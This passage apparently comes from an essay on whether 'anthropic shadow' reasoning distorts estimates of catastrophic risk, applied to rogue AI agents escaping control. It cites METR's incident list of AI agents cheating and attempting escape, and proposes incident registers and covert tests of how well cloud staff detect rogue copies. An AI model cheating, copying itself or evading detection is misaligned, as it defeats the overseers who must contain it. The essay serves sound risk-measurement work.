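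The arithmetic about the 1,000 planets is right, but several critics argue that it should not change anyone's estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) replaces extinction with a catastrophe that may turn the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky have had fewer catastrophes than average, so their record is biased. But a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, so seeing one is evidence that the rate is low. The two effects cancel exactly, so people under a blue sky can use the historical record without correcting for the bias.

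Q also cancels for extinction if we treat our survival as evidence. Let P be the chance of a past catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving one. The chance that no catastrophe happened and we survived is 1 − P, and the chance that one happened and we survived is P × Q. Q does not affect how an analyst uses the record to compare possible values of P, because it either does not appear or multiplies the probability of the record by the same factor for every value.

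Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that we could never have observed our own extinction, so our survival is no evidence of how likely extinction was. The essay tests this with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000, the other once in 1,000, and a player picks one at random and survives. If the player has learned nothing from surviving, switching guns for the next round should make no difference. But a player who always switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving two rounds, compared with about 50 percent for one who keeps the same gun.

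The essay describes one way to rescue the argument. There would have to be many inhabited planets, and we would have to reason as if we were randomly chosen from only the observers at the same point in their planet's history as us. This is another reference class problem, and according to the essay there is no good reason to choose that class.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023) considers the Cold War under the two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Under the first, people should reason as if they were a random observer in whichever world is real, and under the second they should also favour worlds with more observers. Suppose the Cold War was equally likely to have had a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. Survival is 90 times as likely in the safer case, so under both theories the chance that we were in the dangerous one falls from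 50 percent to 1.1 percent. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas also rejects the claim that our survival biases estimates of such risks, and the comparison with survivorship bias.

The critics have the better argument, at least for anyone who accepts that the roulette player has learned something. Those who remain unconvinced can look for evidence that does not depend on our survival, as Tegmark and Bostrom did in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. Their method does not work for dangers that people create.

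For rogue AI, the debate over the anthropic shadow matters less than how short the record is. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction from capable agents is either 1 percent or 10 percent, with both equally likely. Surviving one year lowers the probability of the 10 percent figure only from 50 to 48 percent, even if survival counts fully as evidence. Humanity's survival through centuries of piracy and rebellion adds almost no evidence, because no pirates or rebels could have killed everyone. Smaller AI disasters would leave witnesses, so researchers can learn from them whichever side is right about the shadow.

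### Records that would narrow the range

The most useful record would list every known attempt by AI agents to get out of control, including those that companies stopped within minutes. Existing lists mostly contain cases that somebody found interesting. Of METR's 44 incidents, 18 came from its own tests, where it picked the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, probably more because Anthropic discloses a lot than because its models behave badly. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

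Voluntary reporting could also hide the worst cases. The companies in METR's assessment could withdraw silently before approving the release of any private information, and could ask for redactions. METR wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder. Those would help explain causes, but calculating a rate also requires data on less serious incidents and the number of runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs is a rare example of a company publishing the total number of runs it examined.

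For each incident, a register should record the model, the dates it began and ended, who noticed it and when, whether the agents copied themselves, and whether they earned more than they cost. If the register listed 200 contained outbreaks and no escapes, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the escape rate at 1.5 percent. That limit would apply only to similar models and defences, and 200 outbreaks of one model would count as far fewer than 200 independent cases.

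Comparing two separate lists of incidents can show roughly how many are missing from both. Suppose AI companies find 40 incidents in their logs, cloud providers find 30 in theirs, and 12 appear on both lists. The companies found 12 of the providers' 30, or 40 percent, so their own 40 are probably about 40 percent of the total. The total is then about 100. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither. Biologists use this method to count fish. The estimate is too low if conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists.

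Researchers could also measure detection directly by running harmless test programs that behave like rogue copies, with the consent of senior managers at cloud companies but without telling the staff who look for intruders. The share that staff find each month would replace the current guess. In the worked estimate, narrowing the range for detection and suppression from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.5 would reduce the overall uncertainty from a factor of 20 to about 15. Finding every missing rebel group would reduce it only to about 19. Researchers would have to repeat the tests every few months because newer models may be better at hiding.
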